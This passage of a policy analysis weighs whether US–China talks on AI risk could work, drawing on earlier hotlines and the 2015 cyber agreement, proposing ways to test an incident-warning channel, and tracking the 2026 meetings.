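People who favour the talks argue that rivals need them more than friends do. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1963 or 1972, yet both kept to their arrangements because neither wanted an accidental war. Neither the United States nor China gains if an AI agent attacks hospitals by mistake, and the side that sends a warning risks little beyond embarrassment.

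Sceptics can point to the record of earlier US–China channels. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call and China's defence ministry refused. The year before, Beijing had suspended several sets of military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. Beijing has treated contact as a favour it can withdraw, and is most likely to do so in a crisis.

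The motives for the talks are also in doubt. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". A government that sees the talks mainly as a way to get ahead has a reason to collect information and share little.

The closest precedent partly supports each side. In September 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also promised timely help with investigations of malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking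 its promise. The agreement may have helped for a year or two, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of China's reorganisation of its army and of the American threat of sanctions that preceded the agreement.

Goodwill is useful if it keeps officials in touch. But the two views lead to different predictions about what a government does when giving a warning would hurt it. If talks reduce risk, a government should sometimes report an embarrassing incident before the victim or the press finds out, and should keep answering the other side during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. If talks only signal goodwill, the two governments will use the line while relations are good and stop when they are not.

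Outsiders could test this without seeing the messages if the two governments published each year how many alerts each had sent and how long after the event. Researchers could then compare the totals with publicly known incidents. Exercises would give an earlier indication. Operators tested the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour, often by sending passages of literature, so that they would notice at once if it failed. A joint drill simulating a hospital attack would show whether officials from both sides can find each other, agree on what has happened and get a company to stop an agent.

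### Whether the dialogue has met

It has met once, if the September exchange counts. The Express Tribune called the November session the first, but both governments wrote of the "next exchange", which implies they had already held one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News also counts the September talks, led by Bessent and He, as the first session.

The same newspaper reported that the two governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through their regular economic and trade consultations. Bessent and He meet often on trade, so AI now has regular meetings where it can be discussed, which it did not have after Geneva. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

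The Shenzhen meeting produced the spoken understanding on military AI but no published rules for the channel. The first known US–China working meeting after it was about farm trade. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that officials from the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May, met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By then the session planned for 27 November should have given them something to approve, such as a definition of an incident or the names of the offices that will answer the line.
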